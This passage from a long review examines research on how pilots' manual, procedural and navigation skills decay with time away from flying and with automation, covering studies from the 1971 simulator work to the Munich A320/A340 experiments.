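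This is far from the loss of two standard deviations that the straight line predicts at 24 months. Nearly everything about Fleishman and Parker's task favoured retention, including long training, constant feedback and no list of steps to remember. It therefore shows how well people can retain hand control, but is weak evidence about navigation or fault-finding. Retention studies of pilots test a more realistic mixture of skills.

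The quick recovery is an example of savings in relearning. If a skill took ten hours to learn and two hours to relearn after a break, the saving is eight hours, or 80%. Some of the earliest researchers studied this on themselves. Tatel describes how the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typewriting for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained over 11 days. Another experimenter learned to type over five months and tested his relearning after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. They usually performed worse at first than they had when they stopped, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

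Quick relearning makes skill decay easy to underestimate. If a golfer badly misses the first putt of a retest and holes the next nine, the average looks excellent despite the miss. Tatel used the first attempt or first block of attempts where possible, but many studies reported only an overall score. This is one reason to think that the true losses on a first attempt are larger than the meta-analyses show.

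People can also hide a loss of skill by slowing down. A returning operator who works more carefully may make no more errors than before but take twice as long, so a study that counts only errors will miss the decay. Among studies that measured both speed and accuracy, Tatel found that changes in the two were only weakly correlated (0.16).

### A model of forgetting

The psychologist John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a theory of memory called ACT-R. Its base-level activation equation estimates how easily a person can recall something from when they last used it and how often:

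B = ln(Σ tⱼ⁻ᵈ)

B is the activation of the memory, and a higher value makes recall more likely. The time since the jth practice is tⱼ. The exponent d is the rate of decay (unrelated to the effect size d), and modellers usually set it to 0.5. Σ adds up the contributions of all the practices, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Take a pilot who practised an emergency procedure once, 180 days ago. With d at 0.5, that practice contributes 1/√180, or 0.075, and B is ln(0.075), which is about −2.60. A second pilot has practised the procedure once a month for six months:

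| Days since practice | Contribution |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | 0.183 |
| 60 | 0.129 |
| 90 | 0.105 |
| 120 | 0.091 |
| 150 | 0.082 |
| 180 | 0.075 |
| **Total** | **0.665** |

For the second pilot, B is ln(0.665), or about −0.41. The total is nearly nine times the first pilot's, and B is 2.19 higher.

To turn activation into a probability of recall, the theory uses another equation:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((τ − B)/s))

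Here e is the base of natural logarithms, τ is the activation at which recall has a 50% chance of success, and s is the amount of random variation in memory. If we choose −1.5 for τ and 0.5 for s, the first pilot has about a 10% chance of recalling the procedure and the second about 90%. Other values would give different percentages, so these are only illustrative.

The equation also predicts that forgetting slows down. The contribution of a single practice is 0.149 after 45 days and half that after 180, but it doesn't halve again until day 720. Tatel and Ackerman instead fitted a straight line, which predicts the same loss every month indefinitely.

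One weakness of the basic equation is that it includes no extra benefit for spacing practice out. Six practices in a single day 180 days ago would still give a B of −0.80, closer to the monthly pilot's score than to the score of the pilot who practised once. Experiments have repeatedly found that people remember for longer when they space out their practice, and later versions of the model adjust the decay rate to account for this.

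The equation describes the recall of facts and steps, such as the items in an emergency procedure. ACT-R handles well-practised actions through a separate mechanism. Holding a glide path requires continual small corrections guided by the instruments, and Fleishman and Parker's trainees could still make such corrections after two years. Using the equation to predict how quickly hand-control skill fades is therefore guesswork.

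## What do pilots lose when they stop flying altogether?

In one experiment, people who learned instrument flying in a simulator and then stopped for four months could still control the aircraft, but they had forgotten parts of the procedures. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported the experiment in 1971, and Casner and colleagues discuss it at the start of their study of airline pilots.

The experimenters trained two groups in an aircraft simulator and gave one group twice as much training as the other. Both groups took a retest after four months without practice. The experimenters scored flight control (how accurately people held the required flight path) separately from procedures (discrete steps performed in sequence). The procedural losses were statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. Only some measures of flight control showed statistically significant losses,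 and none of those was large enough to matter in practice.

A statistically significant loss of skill is one that chance is unlikely to explain, but it isn't necessarily dangerous. If a group's average altitude error grew from 40 to 50 feet, for example, the change might be statistically significant, but no examiner would fail a pilot for it.

The experiment is a clean measure of forgetting because the trainees were tested before the break and didn't practice during it. But they had learned the skills in a laboratory course, so the results can't show how much a pilot with thousands of flight hours would lose.

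Later summaries have also broadened the finding a little. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, describes it as a significant deterioration in cognitive skills, a category that includes mental calculation, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. The 1971 result, however, concerned sequences of procedural steps. A pilot can forget a step in a procedure and still work out when to start a descent. The Foundation also reports that regulators at the time used the 1971 research as guidance for recency requirements.

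In *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a later study for NASA, Sitterley (1974) trained experienced pilots to approach and land a simulated space vehicle, then tested them after four months without flying. Pilots who used an improved form of static practice, which doesn't involve flying the simulator, showed no significant loss. Because they rehearsed before the test, their results don't show how much they had forgotten.

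### Longer breaks without a first test

Some studies of longer breaks had no record of how well the pilots flew beforehand. Seltzer and McBrayer (1971), in *A Study of the Effect of Time on the Instrument Skill*, tested 70 private and commercial pilots who had held their certificates for six months to nine years. They concluded that the private pilots had lost instrument skill, but scores were only weakly related to time since certification. Pilots with more instrument experience did better. The study had no scores from when the pilots qualified, so a poor result may mean that the pilot never learned the skill well.

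A 1973 study by Hollister and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had the same gap. The best predictor of a pilot's score was how much they had flown per year since certification, followed by total flight time and years since certification. Together, the three explained only about a quarter of the variation in scores.

The missing measurement is a serious problem because initial skill matters so much. Wallace Prophet's later co-authors cite two reviews, including his 1976 review of mostly military research on flying skills, for the view that the level a pilot originally reached may be the strongest single influence on how much skill remains.

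### Private pilots after 8, 16 and 24 months

Childs, Spears and Prophet (1983), in *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification*, filled this gap by giving people the same flight test when they qualified and at each retest. Their 42 subjects were FAA employees, mostly in engineering and technical jobs, who had just become private pilots. At the retests, each subject flew 29 tasks in about three hours with a check pilot in a Cessna 172, a light single-engine aircraft. The check pilot recorded whether measures such as airspeed and heading stayed within set limits. For example, it counted as an error if the airspeed was more than 5 knots off the assigned value.

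The average error rate rose from about 9% at certification to 38% after 16 months and 42% after 24. (The text gives the first figure as 3.9%, but the increases it reports require 8.9%.) The table shows the percentage of measures that pilots performed correctly on some of the tasks.

| Task | At certification | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Engine run-up and pre-take-off check | 100 | 98 | 100 | 94 |
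| Radio communications | 100 | 93 | 87 | 74 |
| Engine failure in flight | 92 | 88 | 67 | 77 |
| Straight and level flight | 72 | 74 | 76 | 66 |
| Landing at an airfield without a control tower | 94 | 68 | 55 | 51 |
| Following a radio beacon | 79 | 68 | 48 | 50 |
| Flying at minimum controllable airspeed | 83 | 62 | 37 | 39 |
| Steep turns | 79 | 54 | 51 | 38 |
| Climbing at a set rate on instruments | 84 | 56 | 62 | 38 |

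Most of these pilots kept flying. On average, they flew 89 hours in the two years after certification, mainly because many joined other FAA training studies. Only one group, of ten people, had no further training and flew very little. Among the seven who took the first retest, the error rate rose by 26.6 percentage points in eight months.

A second group of 11 had about 40 hours of instrument training during those eight months, and its error rate rose by only 5.8 points. The training postponed the loss but didn't prevent it. Over the next eight months, after most of the training had ended, the error rate rose by another 21.5 points.

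Only four people from the group without training took both of the first two retests, so the study provides little evidence about how a near-complete break affects pilots after the first eight months. By the final test, half of the original 42 had dropped out.

### Why steep turns got worse

The results for private pilots seem to contradict the 1971 experiment. Steep turns and flight at minimum controllable airspeed both depend heavily on hand control, yet performance on each fell by more than 40 points. Performance in handling an engine failure, which requires remembering a procedure, fell by 15 points. Performance on the engine run-up hardly changed, because the pilots had a checklist and remembered to use it.

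Part of the explanation may be how the researchers scored errors. Mengelkoch and colleagues asked whether a loss was large enough to matter operationally, whereas Childs and colleagues counted every measure outside its limits as an error, whether the deviation was trivial or dangerous. They say that pilots who make many errors also tend to make critical ones. The private pilots were also beginners, with an average of about 73 flying hours when they qualified, so their control skills may not have been secure enough to last.

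Another explanation, from Childs and colleagues, is that much of the apparent loss of control skill was really forgetting. A pilot who climbs through the assigned altitude may have handled the controls badly, forgotten the altitude, or remembered it but started levelling off too late. The check pilot's form recorded the same error in each case.

The researchers looked for forgetting by picking out errors in the 24-month results that seemed mainly mental. Every pilot failed to understand or comply with at least one message from air traffic control. Seventy per cent used the wrong procedure to enter a practice stall, and 52% did not turn on the carburettor heat after a simulated engine failure. The researchers concluded that most of the loss probably came from forgetting what each stage of a task requires.

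That conclusion is plausible but weakly supported. The researchers chose the errors after seeing the data, and they don't say how many pilots made each one at certification. Some of the most striking examples, such as the 83% who misjudged the time en route, come from cross-country planning. The researchers had excluded that task from their main analysis because its error rates varied so irregularly between tests.

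*Irregularity of Flight and Slow-Flight Practice* (2025), a study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, cites earlier research showing that skill in low-speed flight fades rapidly in pilots who fly less than about 51 hours in eight months.

### Can pilots tell what they have lost?

Before the eight-month test, the private pilots predicted how well they would do on each task, and afterwards they rated how well they had done. For overall performance, their predictions correlated at 0.50 with the check pilot's results, and their later ratings at 0.69. For individual tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.69 and averaged 0.36.

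The pilots therefore had some idea of how good they were overall but were poor at identifying their particular weaknesses. The abstract's description of their ability to judge specific tasks as "negligible" is too strong, since a correlation of 0.36 is weak but not zero. The correlations also show only whether the pilots who expected to do better than others did so. They could be the same even if all the pilots had underestimated how far they had declined.

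Pilots' average score on a written test fell from 91.5% at certification to 82.2% eight months later. An individual pilot's score had no statistically significant relationship with errors in the air, so the test could not substitute for assessing pilots in flight.

These results are a reason for caution about surveys such as Robert Wright's 1973 survey for the US Army. In it, aviators who had spent time in non-flying posts judged that their instrument flying had suffered more than their visual flying. That fits the idea that mentally demanding skills fade faster, but the survey recorded only what pilots believed about their skills.

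### Airline pilots away for up to two years

In a study for the FAA, Lubold and colleagues tested 24 much more experienced pilots, 21 of whom had more than 10,000 flying hours. Half flew an Airbus A320 simulator and half a Boeing 737 simulator. Eight met the US recency requirement, eight had last flown their airliner 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had been away for 12 to 24 months.

Each pilot worked through seven scenarios that made up one flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, beginning with the paperwork and ending with the landing. The scenarios included a request to climb quickly, a holding pattern and a speed restriction during the descent, but no equipment failures. A second pilot handled the usual supporting duties. After each scenario, the researchers asked the pilot to explain what they had done and why, and compared the answers with video and simulator recordings.

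The clearest losses were in using the automation. Three of the eight pilots who had been away longest took off without switching on the flight director. One noticed within seconds, but the other two took 10 to 15 seconds to work out what was wrong and then couldn't find the switch. One pilot who couldn't sort out the automatic modes disconnected the automation and flew by hand.

Pilots in this group could also say what information they wanted from the flight management computer, but had to search for pages they had once known. Among the Boeing 737 pilots, those away for 12 to 24 months were significantly slower than current pilots to prepare the flight deck and brief the departure. The A320 groups showed no significant difference, but each had only four pilots, so only a very large difference would have been detectable.

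The pilots retained other knowledge better, including the terrain around Phoenix, the habits of controllers at Los Angeles and the normal profile of a flight. Lubold and colleagues concluded that collecting information, integrating it and estimating were more vulnerable to decay than predicting, planning and communicating.

The study provides much less evidence about hand control, because all the pilots could use the autopilot. Airspeed during the take-off and climb was similar across the groups, apart from two pilots who had forgotten the flight director. In the A320, the pilots away longest engaged the autopilot at an average of 1,675 feet, compared with 2,475 feet for current pilots. Some said they felt less confident. In the 737, the averages were nearly the same, at 3,725 and 3,825 feet.

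### What time away did not explain

Some weaknesses had no clear connection with time away from flying. Three of the eight current pilots made errors in programming the holding pattern, as did six of the eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and three of the eight who had been away longest. Pilots' plans for the hold also varied in quality, but not with the length of the break. Some pilots chose a minimum fuel level and relaxed, while others kept looking for better places to divert. Lubold and colleagues suggest that changes in technology and procedures, or mental overload, might contribute to such weaknesses, but didn't test either explanation.

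Age is another possible explanation for the differences that did appear. The A320 pilots who had been away averaged just over 65, compared with 58 for the current ones. In the 737 groups, those away longest averaged nearly 65, compared with 48 for the current pilots. US airline pilots must retire from airline flying at 65, so many of the absent pilots had probably left for good and had little reason to rehearse. However, 11 of the 24 still flew privately, so they had not stopped flying completely.

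Eleven of the absent pilots returned for a second session about five months later, so the researchers could compare each pilot's two performances. Two who had been away for nearly 24 months or longer could no longer recall the exact rules of thumb for fuel and weight that they had remembered the first time. Some pilots found information more slowly, and three set the flaps wrongly, although all three caught the mistake before take-off. Their take-offs were otherwise much the same as before. These comparisons avoid the differences in age and background between the groups, but the first session also gave the pilots practice. Of the six who had got the holding pattern wrong in that session, four got it right in the second.

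One result from the second session is unreliable. Controllers asked the pilots to climb from 26,000 to 32,000 feet within three minutes, and the researchers say three of the five who agreed miscalculated the climb rate. The researchers give the correct rate as 1,666 feet per minute, which would be right for a climb of 5,000 feet, but this climb was 6,000 feet and required 2,000 feet per minute. Either the report misprints the starting altitude or the researchers had the wrong rate, in which case they may have marked correct answers as wrong.

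The researchers calculated that they needed 32 pilots for adequate statistical power, and they treat their numbers as secondary to what they saw and heard. The study is therefore better evidence of what pilots can forget than of how much they forget. Finding no difference between groups isn't evidence that time away from flying had no effect.

### Pilots grounded by the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic interrupted the flying of thousands of airline pilots who expected to return, so they fit this question better than retired pilots do. IATA's pooled flight data showed a sharp rise in unstable approaches in spring 2020, as traffic collapsed. The data measure performance, but for flights rather than individual pilots, and lack of practice is only one possible cause of the rise. With few aircraft around, for example, controllers can offer shortcuts that leave a crew less distance to descend and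 slow down.

Pilots also sent reports to NASA's confidential incident reporting system blaming mistakes on being out of practice. These reports give examples of what goes wrong, such as a forgotten switch or a missed radio call, but they can't show how often it happens, because reporting is voluntary and pilots who have just returned to work can easily blame the break for any mistake. A more direct measurement comes from comparing pilots' simulator grades before and after the break with those of colleagues who kept flying.

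### Pilots who fly every week with the autopilot on

Lubold and colleagues saw the clearest losses in using the flight director and the flight management computer. Pilots who fly every week are least likely to suffer these losses, because they use both on every trip. The 1971 result is more relevant to tasks that the autopilot and computer have taken over completely.

The private pilots provide some evidence that practicing one task helps preserve skill at others. At eight months, those who had early instrument training made fewer errors than those who trained later. This was true of all nine tasks that the training had left out, including landings on short runways, and six of the nine differences were statistically significant. Airline pilots may get a similar benefit from their few minutes of hand flying on each trip, but the private pilots got theirs from about 40 hours of concentrated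 training.

None of these studies included a group that kept flying regularly with the autopilot on, so they can't separate the effects of automation from the effects of not flying at all. Separating them requires tests of working pilots who differ in how much they fly by hand.

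## Does flying with the autopilot on weaken hand control?

Airline pilots who make few landings fly less precisely by hand than colleagues who make many. The best evidence comes from simulator experiments in Munich, which link the difference to recent practice. The experiments can't show that automation caused it, because all the pilots in them flew highly automated aircraft.

Andreas Haslbeck of the Technical University of Munich and Hans-Juergen Hoermann of the German Aerospace Center reported the largest of these experiments in *Flying the Needles*. The 126 pilots all worked for one European airline, whose rostering department picked them at random.

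### Four groups of pilots

Haslbeck and Hoermann grouped the pilots by rank and by fleet, with short-haul pilots flying the Airbus A320 and long-haul pilots flying the larger A340. The averages below come from *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a second analysis of the same flights. The landing figures include only landings each pilot made personally.

| Group | Pilots | Landings in past 30 days | Age | Total flight hours | Hours on this type | Years since flight school |
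|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 30.1 | 3,438 | 2,415 | 5.8 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 36.4 | 7,204 | 3,469 | 12.2 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 43.0 | 11,276 | 3,847 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 49.8 | 14,969 | 2,909 | 24.4 |

The pilots get older and more experienced with each row down the table, but the number of landings falls, rises and falls again. If skill simply faded with the years since flight school, each group should fly worse than the one above it. If recent practice matters more, the short-haul captains should fly better than the long-haul first officers, who are almost seven years younger.

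### Scoring an approach in dots

Each pilot flew an approach to Munich in a full-motion simulator. About eight minutes before touchdown, the autopilot and flight director failed, leaving the pilot with raw data. Autothrust still worked, but most pilots set the thrust by hand. The wind gusted up to 22 knots, and cloud hid the runway until the aircraft descended to 270 feet. The researchers considered these conditions well within the ability of a proficient pilot.

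Cockpit scales marked with dots show how far the aircraft has strayed from the localizer and the glide path. Licensing rules allow deviations of up to one dot to either side of the localizer and one dot above or below the glide path. Each dot represents an angle, so a one-dot deviation is a shorter distance near the runway than several miles out.

The simulator recorded both deviations throughout the approach. To reduce such a recording to a single number, researchers often use the root mean square error:

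RMSE = √(mean error² + standard deviation²)

The mean error shows whether the aircraft was generally to one side of the beam, and the standard deviation shows how much it wandered. RMSE combines the two, so very different approaches can score as equally good. A pilot who flies the whole approach 0.4 dots to the right has a mean error of 0.4, a standard deviation of zero and an RMSE of 0.4. A pilot who weaves across the beam may have a mean error of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives the same RMSE.

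### What the Munich experiments found

Fleet predicted precision better than any other factor in the study of 126 pilots, and the long-haul pilots flew less precisely. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than years since flight school, total flight hours or hours on the aircraft type. Rank and age had minor effects. A captain with 15,000 hours and three landings in the past month was therefore likely to fly a less precise approach than a first officer with 3,400 hours and 16 landings.

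An earlier report from the same project gives a better idea of the size of the difference. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared only the two extremes, 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. They recorded each pilot's largest deviation in each direction, in dots, and averaged the results:

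| Largest deviation | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left of the localizer | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Right of the localizer | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Above the glide path | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Below the glide path | 0.47 | 0.27 |

The captains' largest deviations were roughly 1.7 to 2.2 times the first officers', but every average was within the one-dot limit. However, seven of the 27 captains (26%) exceeded the limit at least once, compared with two of the 30 first officers (7%). Exceeding it can fail a pilot in a licence test. The captains' results also varied more from pilot to pilot, so a long gap between landings apparently affects some pilots much more than others.

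Haslbeck and colleagues also calculated an RMSE for each pilot, but the published figures look wrong. The captains' average for the localizer is 0.025 dots. If a typical captain's largest deviation was 0.65 dots, an RMSE that low would require the aircraft to swing out that far and return in a fraction of a second, which no airliner can do. The maximum deviations are easier to interpret and can be compared directly with the licence limit.

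The 57 pilots were probably among the 126 in the larger study, so their results do not independently confirm it. Their ages, hours and landings closely match those of the corresponding groups in the larger study's table, whose data came from two experiments in 2011 and 2013.

### What the pilots did with the stick

In *Stirring the Pot*, the researchers split the RMSE into mean error and standard deviation to see how pilots flew. A pilot whose mean error exceeded the standard deviation was following a "steady path", flying smoothly but leaving small errors uncorrected. A pilot whose standard deviation was larger was an "optimizer", who kept making corrections. On the localizer, 47% of the long-haul approach segments followed the steady path, compared with 35% of the short-haul ones. On the glide path, optimizing was the more common strategy in both fleets, at 57% for long-haul and 78% for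 short-haul.

So some long-haul pilots may have been less precise by choice. Accepting a small, stable error saves effort, and it may be good judgement for a tired pilot with other things to do. But every pilot had instructions to fly as accurately as possible, so choice is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Pilots who moved the stick mainly along one axis at a time, either pitch or roll, also deviated less. On these Airbus types, the flight control computers make up for the lift an aircraft loses in a turn, so the pilot can correct bank and pitch separately, as instructors recommend. In a preliminary analysis from the same project, long-haul captains made more stick inputs than short-haul first officers, and more on both axes at once. That suggests a less efficient technique, although the A340 they flew may simply need different inputs.

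### Pilots at one airline on one type

Comparing pilots who all fly the same aircraft avoids that problem. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fares airline. Their experience ranged from 500 to 17,900 hours. In the previous month they had flown an average of 25 sectors and three extended manual approaches, in which the pilot disconnects the autopilot before the final approach or soon after it begins. Some had flown ten of these and others none.

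The test was harder than the one in Munich. The pilots flew with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They slowed the aircraft, joined the localizer and followed the glide path in a crosswind. The cloud was lower than reported, so they had to abandon the landing and climb away on one engine.

An examiner graded each pilot's handling from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 or 2 meant that the flying was tolerable but not a model for others, and 22% of the pilots scored in that range. A second examiner independently graded 16 of the flights and agreed with the first on 15, so the grades were fairly reliable. All the pilots had just passed a two-day licence check, so they were well warmed up, and the differences between them may have been smaller than on an ordinary working day.

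Ebbatson also analysed how the pilots moved the controls, separating the movements into slow and fast components and measuring the power, or strength, of each. Skilled pilots tend to hold the same path with smaller inputs because they anticipate what the aircraft will do instead of reacting to it. The thesis includes an earlier study of students learning to fly a jet. They followed the localizer and glide path no more accurately late in the course than near the beginning, but the power of their pitch and roll inputs had fallen by 60 to 80%, and they held their airspeed more steadily.

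Among the 737 pilots, total flight hours had no significant relationship with any measure of performance, but those who had recently flown more manual approaches held a steadier airspeed on the approach. After allowing for total hours, the correlation between the number of recent manual approaches and the variation in speed was −0.44, so differences in recent practice accounted for about 19% of the remaining differences in speed control. Recent practice had no significant correlation with accuracy on the localizer or the glide path, the two things the Munich researchers measured.

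Ebbatson concluded that recent hand flying matters more to hand control than experience built up over a career. The thesis lists 12 significant correlations for recent practice and six for hours flown on older, less automated aircraft. However, judging by the printed probabilities, the recent-practice results appear to come from a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach, and the older-aircraft results from a two-sided one. If both had used a two-sided test, only five of the 12 recent-practice results would remain significant, and the count would no longer favour recent practice. Chance alone would also make about four of the 74 measures appear significant.

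The airspeed result holds under the stricter test, and career experience had no comparable link with how well pilots held their speed or path. The evidence for recent practice therefore comes mainly from one measure in 46 of the 66 pilots. That measure is important because an aircraft that gets too slow can stall, which is more serious than being slightly off the localizer.

This correlation has more than one possible explanation. Pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often. Ebbatson controlled for total career hours but not for sectors flown that month, which ranged from none to 60 per pilot, so pilots with many manual approaches may simply have flown more.

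Hand flying outside work could also matter. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, cites research suggesting that pilots with extensive hand-flying experience in light aircraft often have stronger manual skills when they move to automated cockpits. This doesn't show how long those skills last. In Ebbatson's sample, 72% of the pilots did no significant flying outside their jobs.

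### Older aircraft and older studies

In 1995, Patrick Veillette compared airline pilots who flew different versions of the same basic jet. One version had traditional instruments and little automation, while the other had electronic displays and much more automation. The pilots, who had not volunteered, followed a course and flew an instrument approach in a simulator. Those used to the more automated version deviated significantly more.

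Of these studies, Veillette's tests most directly whether automation weakens hand control, because the aircraft were so similar. Its main weakness, as Ebbatson points out, is that it did not record each pilot's experience in detail. Veillette assumed that everyone in the automated group had done about the same amount of recent hand flying, which is unlikely, and found that their performance varied considerably. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore have come from the pilots' earlier careers. The study is also more than 30 years old, and many of its pilots would have learned the job on conventional aircraft, unlike many airline pilots today.

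Ebbatson also describes a 2006 study by Young, Fanjoy and Suckow, who observed pilots in simulator checks for airline jobs. They found some evidence that pilots with more faith in automation had weaker manual skills. But the researchers used an observer's ratings without showing that the ratings were reliable, and few of their results were statistically significant.

Gillen tested 30 US airline pilots, with no conventional group for comparison. The pilots flew a take-off, an engine failure during take-off, a holding pattern, an instrument approach and a missed approach, all on raw data and without a briefing. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. A 4 met the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence, a 3 meant minor deviations that the pilot promptly corrected, and a 2 meant a major deviation, such as a localizer needle at full scale for more than ten seconds.

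The average grades ranged from 3.2 for the take-off to less than 2.4 for the holding pattern, all short of the licence standard. An average near 3 still indicates basically competent flying, but the holding pattern result is more worrying, because an average below 2.4 means at least ten of the 30 pilots scored 1 or 2.

These grades fit the idea that unused skills fade, since pilots usually fly the take-off by hand and almost never fly a holding pattern on raw data. But a holding pattern also requires working out the aircraft's position without a map, so the low grade for it may reflect weak navigation more than weak hand control.

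Gillen also found no significant difference between pilots of large, mostly long-haul aircraft and pilots of smaller ones, although the second group made many more landings. This seems to contradict the Munich result, but with only 12 pilots in one group and 18 in the other, Gillen was unlikely to detect a difference smaller than about one standard deviation. The pilots of larger aircraft also had more experience of older aircraft types, which may have partly made up for their lack of recent landings. The result is weak evidence that there is no gap, but it is a reason not to assume that every airline has the one found in Munich.

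### Automation or too few landings?

*Flying the Needles* compared pilots of the A320 and A340, which are both highly automated and have deliberately similar cockpits. Pilots in both fleets leave the autopilot on for most of a flight. The fleets differ most clearly in the number of take-offs and landings, when pilots are most likely to fly by hand. The experiment therefore didn't compare more automation with less, although the paper's full title attributes the erosion of pilots' skills to flight deck automation.

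If the Munich pilots flew by hand for about four minutes on each flight they flew themselves, as in the A319 fleet described earlier, the short-haul pilots would have got roughly a little over an hour of hand flying a month, and the long-haul pilots roughly 10 to 14 minutes.

Automation may still be part of the cause. A long-haul pilot in an aircraft with no autopilot would make just as few landings but would spend hours holding height and heading by hand. The autopilot removes that practice, so the pilot has to rely on take-offs and landings, and long-haul schedules include very few of them. On this view, neither the automation nor the schedule does much harm alone. The short-haul results seem to support this, since those pilots also use the autopilot for most of each flight and still fly precisely. But they were not compared with pilots of conventional aircraft, so they may have lost some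 precision too.

It's also unclear how much of the approach a pilot must fly by hand to benefit. The last 1,000 feet may give enough practice, or disconnecting the autopilot at 5,000 feet may help much more. To find out, researchers would have to compare pilots who make the same number of landings but take over at different heights. Ebbatson's count of extended manual approaches comes closest to this, but it isn't adjusted for the number of sectors each pilot flew, so pilots with higher counts may simply have flown more.

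### Other differences between the fleets

In the Munich experiments, the long-haul pilots all flew an A340 simulator and the short-haul pilots an A320 simulator. An A340 is more than four times as heavy, so it responds differently when it has drifted off course. Haslbeck and colleagues argue that this shouldn't matter much, because Airbus designed the two types to handle alike, with comparable rates of pitch and roll, and the heavier aircraft may be steadier in gusts. They also note that the same licence limits apply to both types. The limits are therefore a fair test of whether a pilot is good enough, but they don't prove that the two aircraft are equally easy to fly. Testing pilots qualified on both types in each simulator would show how much of the difference between the groups comes from the aircraft.

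The captains and first officers also differed in their training, at least among the 57 pilots in the 2014 report. In their last two simulator sessions before the experiment, the captains had concentrated on operational decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. The first officers' advantage may therefore have come partly from recent simulator training. This still supports a link between practice and precision, but it weakens the evidence that the practice came from landings during line operations.

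Age is less of a problem. Among the 57 pilots, the long-haul captains were 20 years older than the first officers, so age could have explained the whole difference in performance. In the four-group design, however, fleet predicted performance better than age did, which largely resolves this concern. Haslbeck and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which the landing skill of experienced airline-qualified pilots did not decline strongly with age.

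Long-haul pilots also cross time zones and work through the night, so they may arrive at a test more tired. The plan for the experiment, *Manual flying skills under the influence of performance shaping factors* (Haslbeck, Schubert and colleagues, 2012), listed fatigue as one of the influences to study, along with training and practice. The researchers tested all 57 pilots at night, which made conditions more equal for the two groups. But a pilot still recovering from a flight across several time zones could do worse at any hour, and that would look like a loss of skill.

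The most serious gap is that none of these studies tested the same pilots before they began flying highly automated aircraft or moved to long-haul schedules. Ebbatson recommended repeatedly testing pilots as they go through such a change. The Munich captains, at least, probably once had the skill, since they had all passed licence tests with the same one-dot limit and presumably made landings far more often earlier in their careers.

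The ages and flight hours in the four groups suggest that pilots at this airline usually move from short-haul first officer to long-haul first officer, then to short-haul captain and long-haul captain. If so, many of the short-haul captains had spent years as long-haul first officers, making only two or three landings a month, and had since regained their precision. That would mean the loss of precision is reversible, but this is an inference from group averages, and only a study that follows individual pilots could confirm it.

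The studies also can't show whether weaker hand control is a lasting loss or temporary rustiness, because each Munich pilot flew only one scored approach and each of Ebbatson's pilots flew the exercise only once.

### Precision and safety

As with the private pilots, whether hand control appears to weaken depends partly on how researchers score it. Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots' hand control mostly held up, but they scored it, as the Flight Safety Foundation explains, by the share of tasks on which a pilot made at least one operationally significant error. A pilot who used to stay within 0.3 dots of the glide path and now strays by 0.6 has become half as precise. This change would show up in finer scoring but not in a count of significant errors, because both approaches are acceptable.

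The Munich data show the same thing within a single experiment. Captains and first officers differed in the size of their deviations by far more than chance could plausibly explain. The evidence is much weaker if we count only the pilots who exceeded the one-dot limit, who were seven captains and two first officers. A difference at least that unusual would occur in about 7% of experiments even if both groups were equally likely to exceed the limit. A researcher who looked only at those counts could reasonably have reported no statistically significant difference.

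Small studies are especially likely to miss rare, serious errors. If one airline pilot in 20 would make a dangerous error on a particular task, a study of 16 pilots, the number Casner and colleagues tested, would have a 44% chance of recording no such error. Fine-grained scores avoid this problem because every pilot's score provides information, including the scores of those who never come near the limit.

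Fine scores have the opposite weakness, since they can make harmless differences look important. The study of 57 pilots used the largest deviation from anywhere on the approach, so a wobble at 3,000 feet, just after the pilot had taken over, counted as much as one at 300 feet. The airline required its pilots to be stable on the approach by 1,000 feet, and a crew that wasn't stable could abandon the landing and try again. A deviation of more than one dot, which would fail a licence test, would therefore usually not be dangerous on a real flight.

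Lost precision matters more when something else goes wrong. At their highest point above the glide path, the long-haul captains were on average 0.2 dots from the limit, and the first officers 0.52 dots. A problem that added 0.3 dots, such as a stronger gust or a distracting alarm, would take the average captain past the limit but not the average first officer. Pilots who concentrate harder on holding the path also have less attention left for finding out what has failed. The Munich experiments didn't measure this, because the pilots had no fault to diagnose beyond the loss of the autopilot and flight director.

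## Do navigation and fault-finding skills fade faster?

Experienced airline pilots can often still control an aircraft well by hand, yet make serious mistakes when navigating without the computer or diagnosing a faulty instrument. Casner and colleagues found this in a Boeing 747 simulator, and their 2014 study is the main evidence that routine automation harms cognitive flying skill more than hand-control skill. It is weaker evidence that cognitive skill fades faster, because the pilots still handled the controls around take-off and landing, but none reported ever practising navigation without the computer.

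### Five hours in a 747 simulator

The 16 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, flew the 747-400 for US airlines and volunteered for the study. They averaged 17,844 flight hours, 623 of them in the past year. They had spent 73% of their flying time in aircraft with a flight management computer. For a pilot with average experience, the other 27% comes to about 4,800 hours, so many had probably once routinely navigated without the computer.

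Each of them sat beside another 747 pilot, who carried out requests but gave no advice. Most of the 16 pilots had never flown to Memphis, the airport in the exercises, so they couldn't rely on local knowledge.

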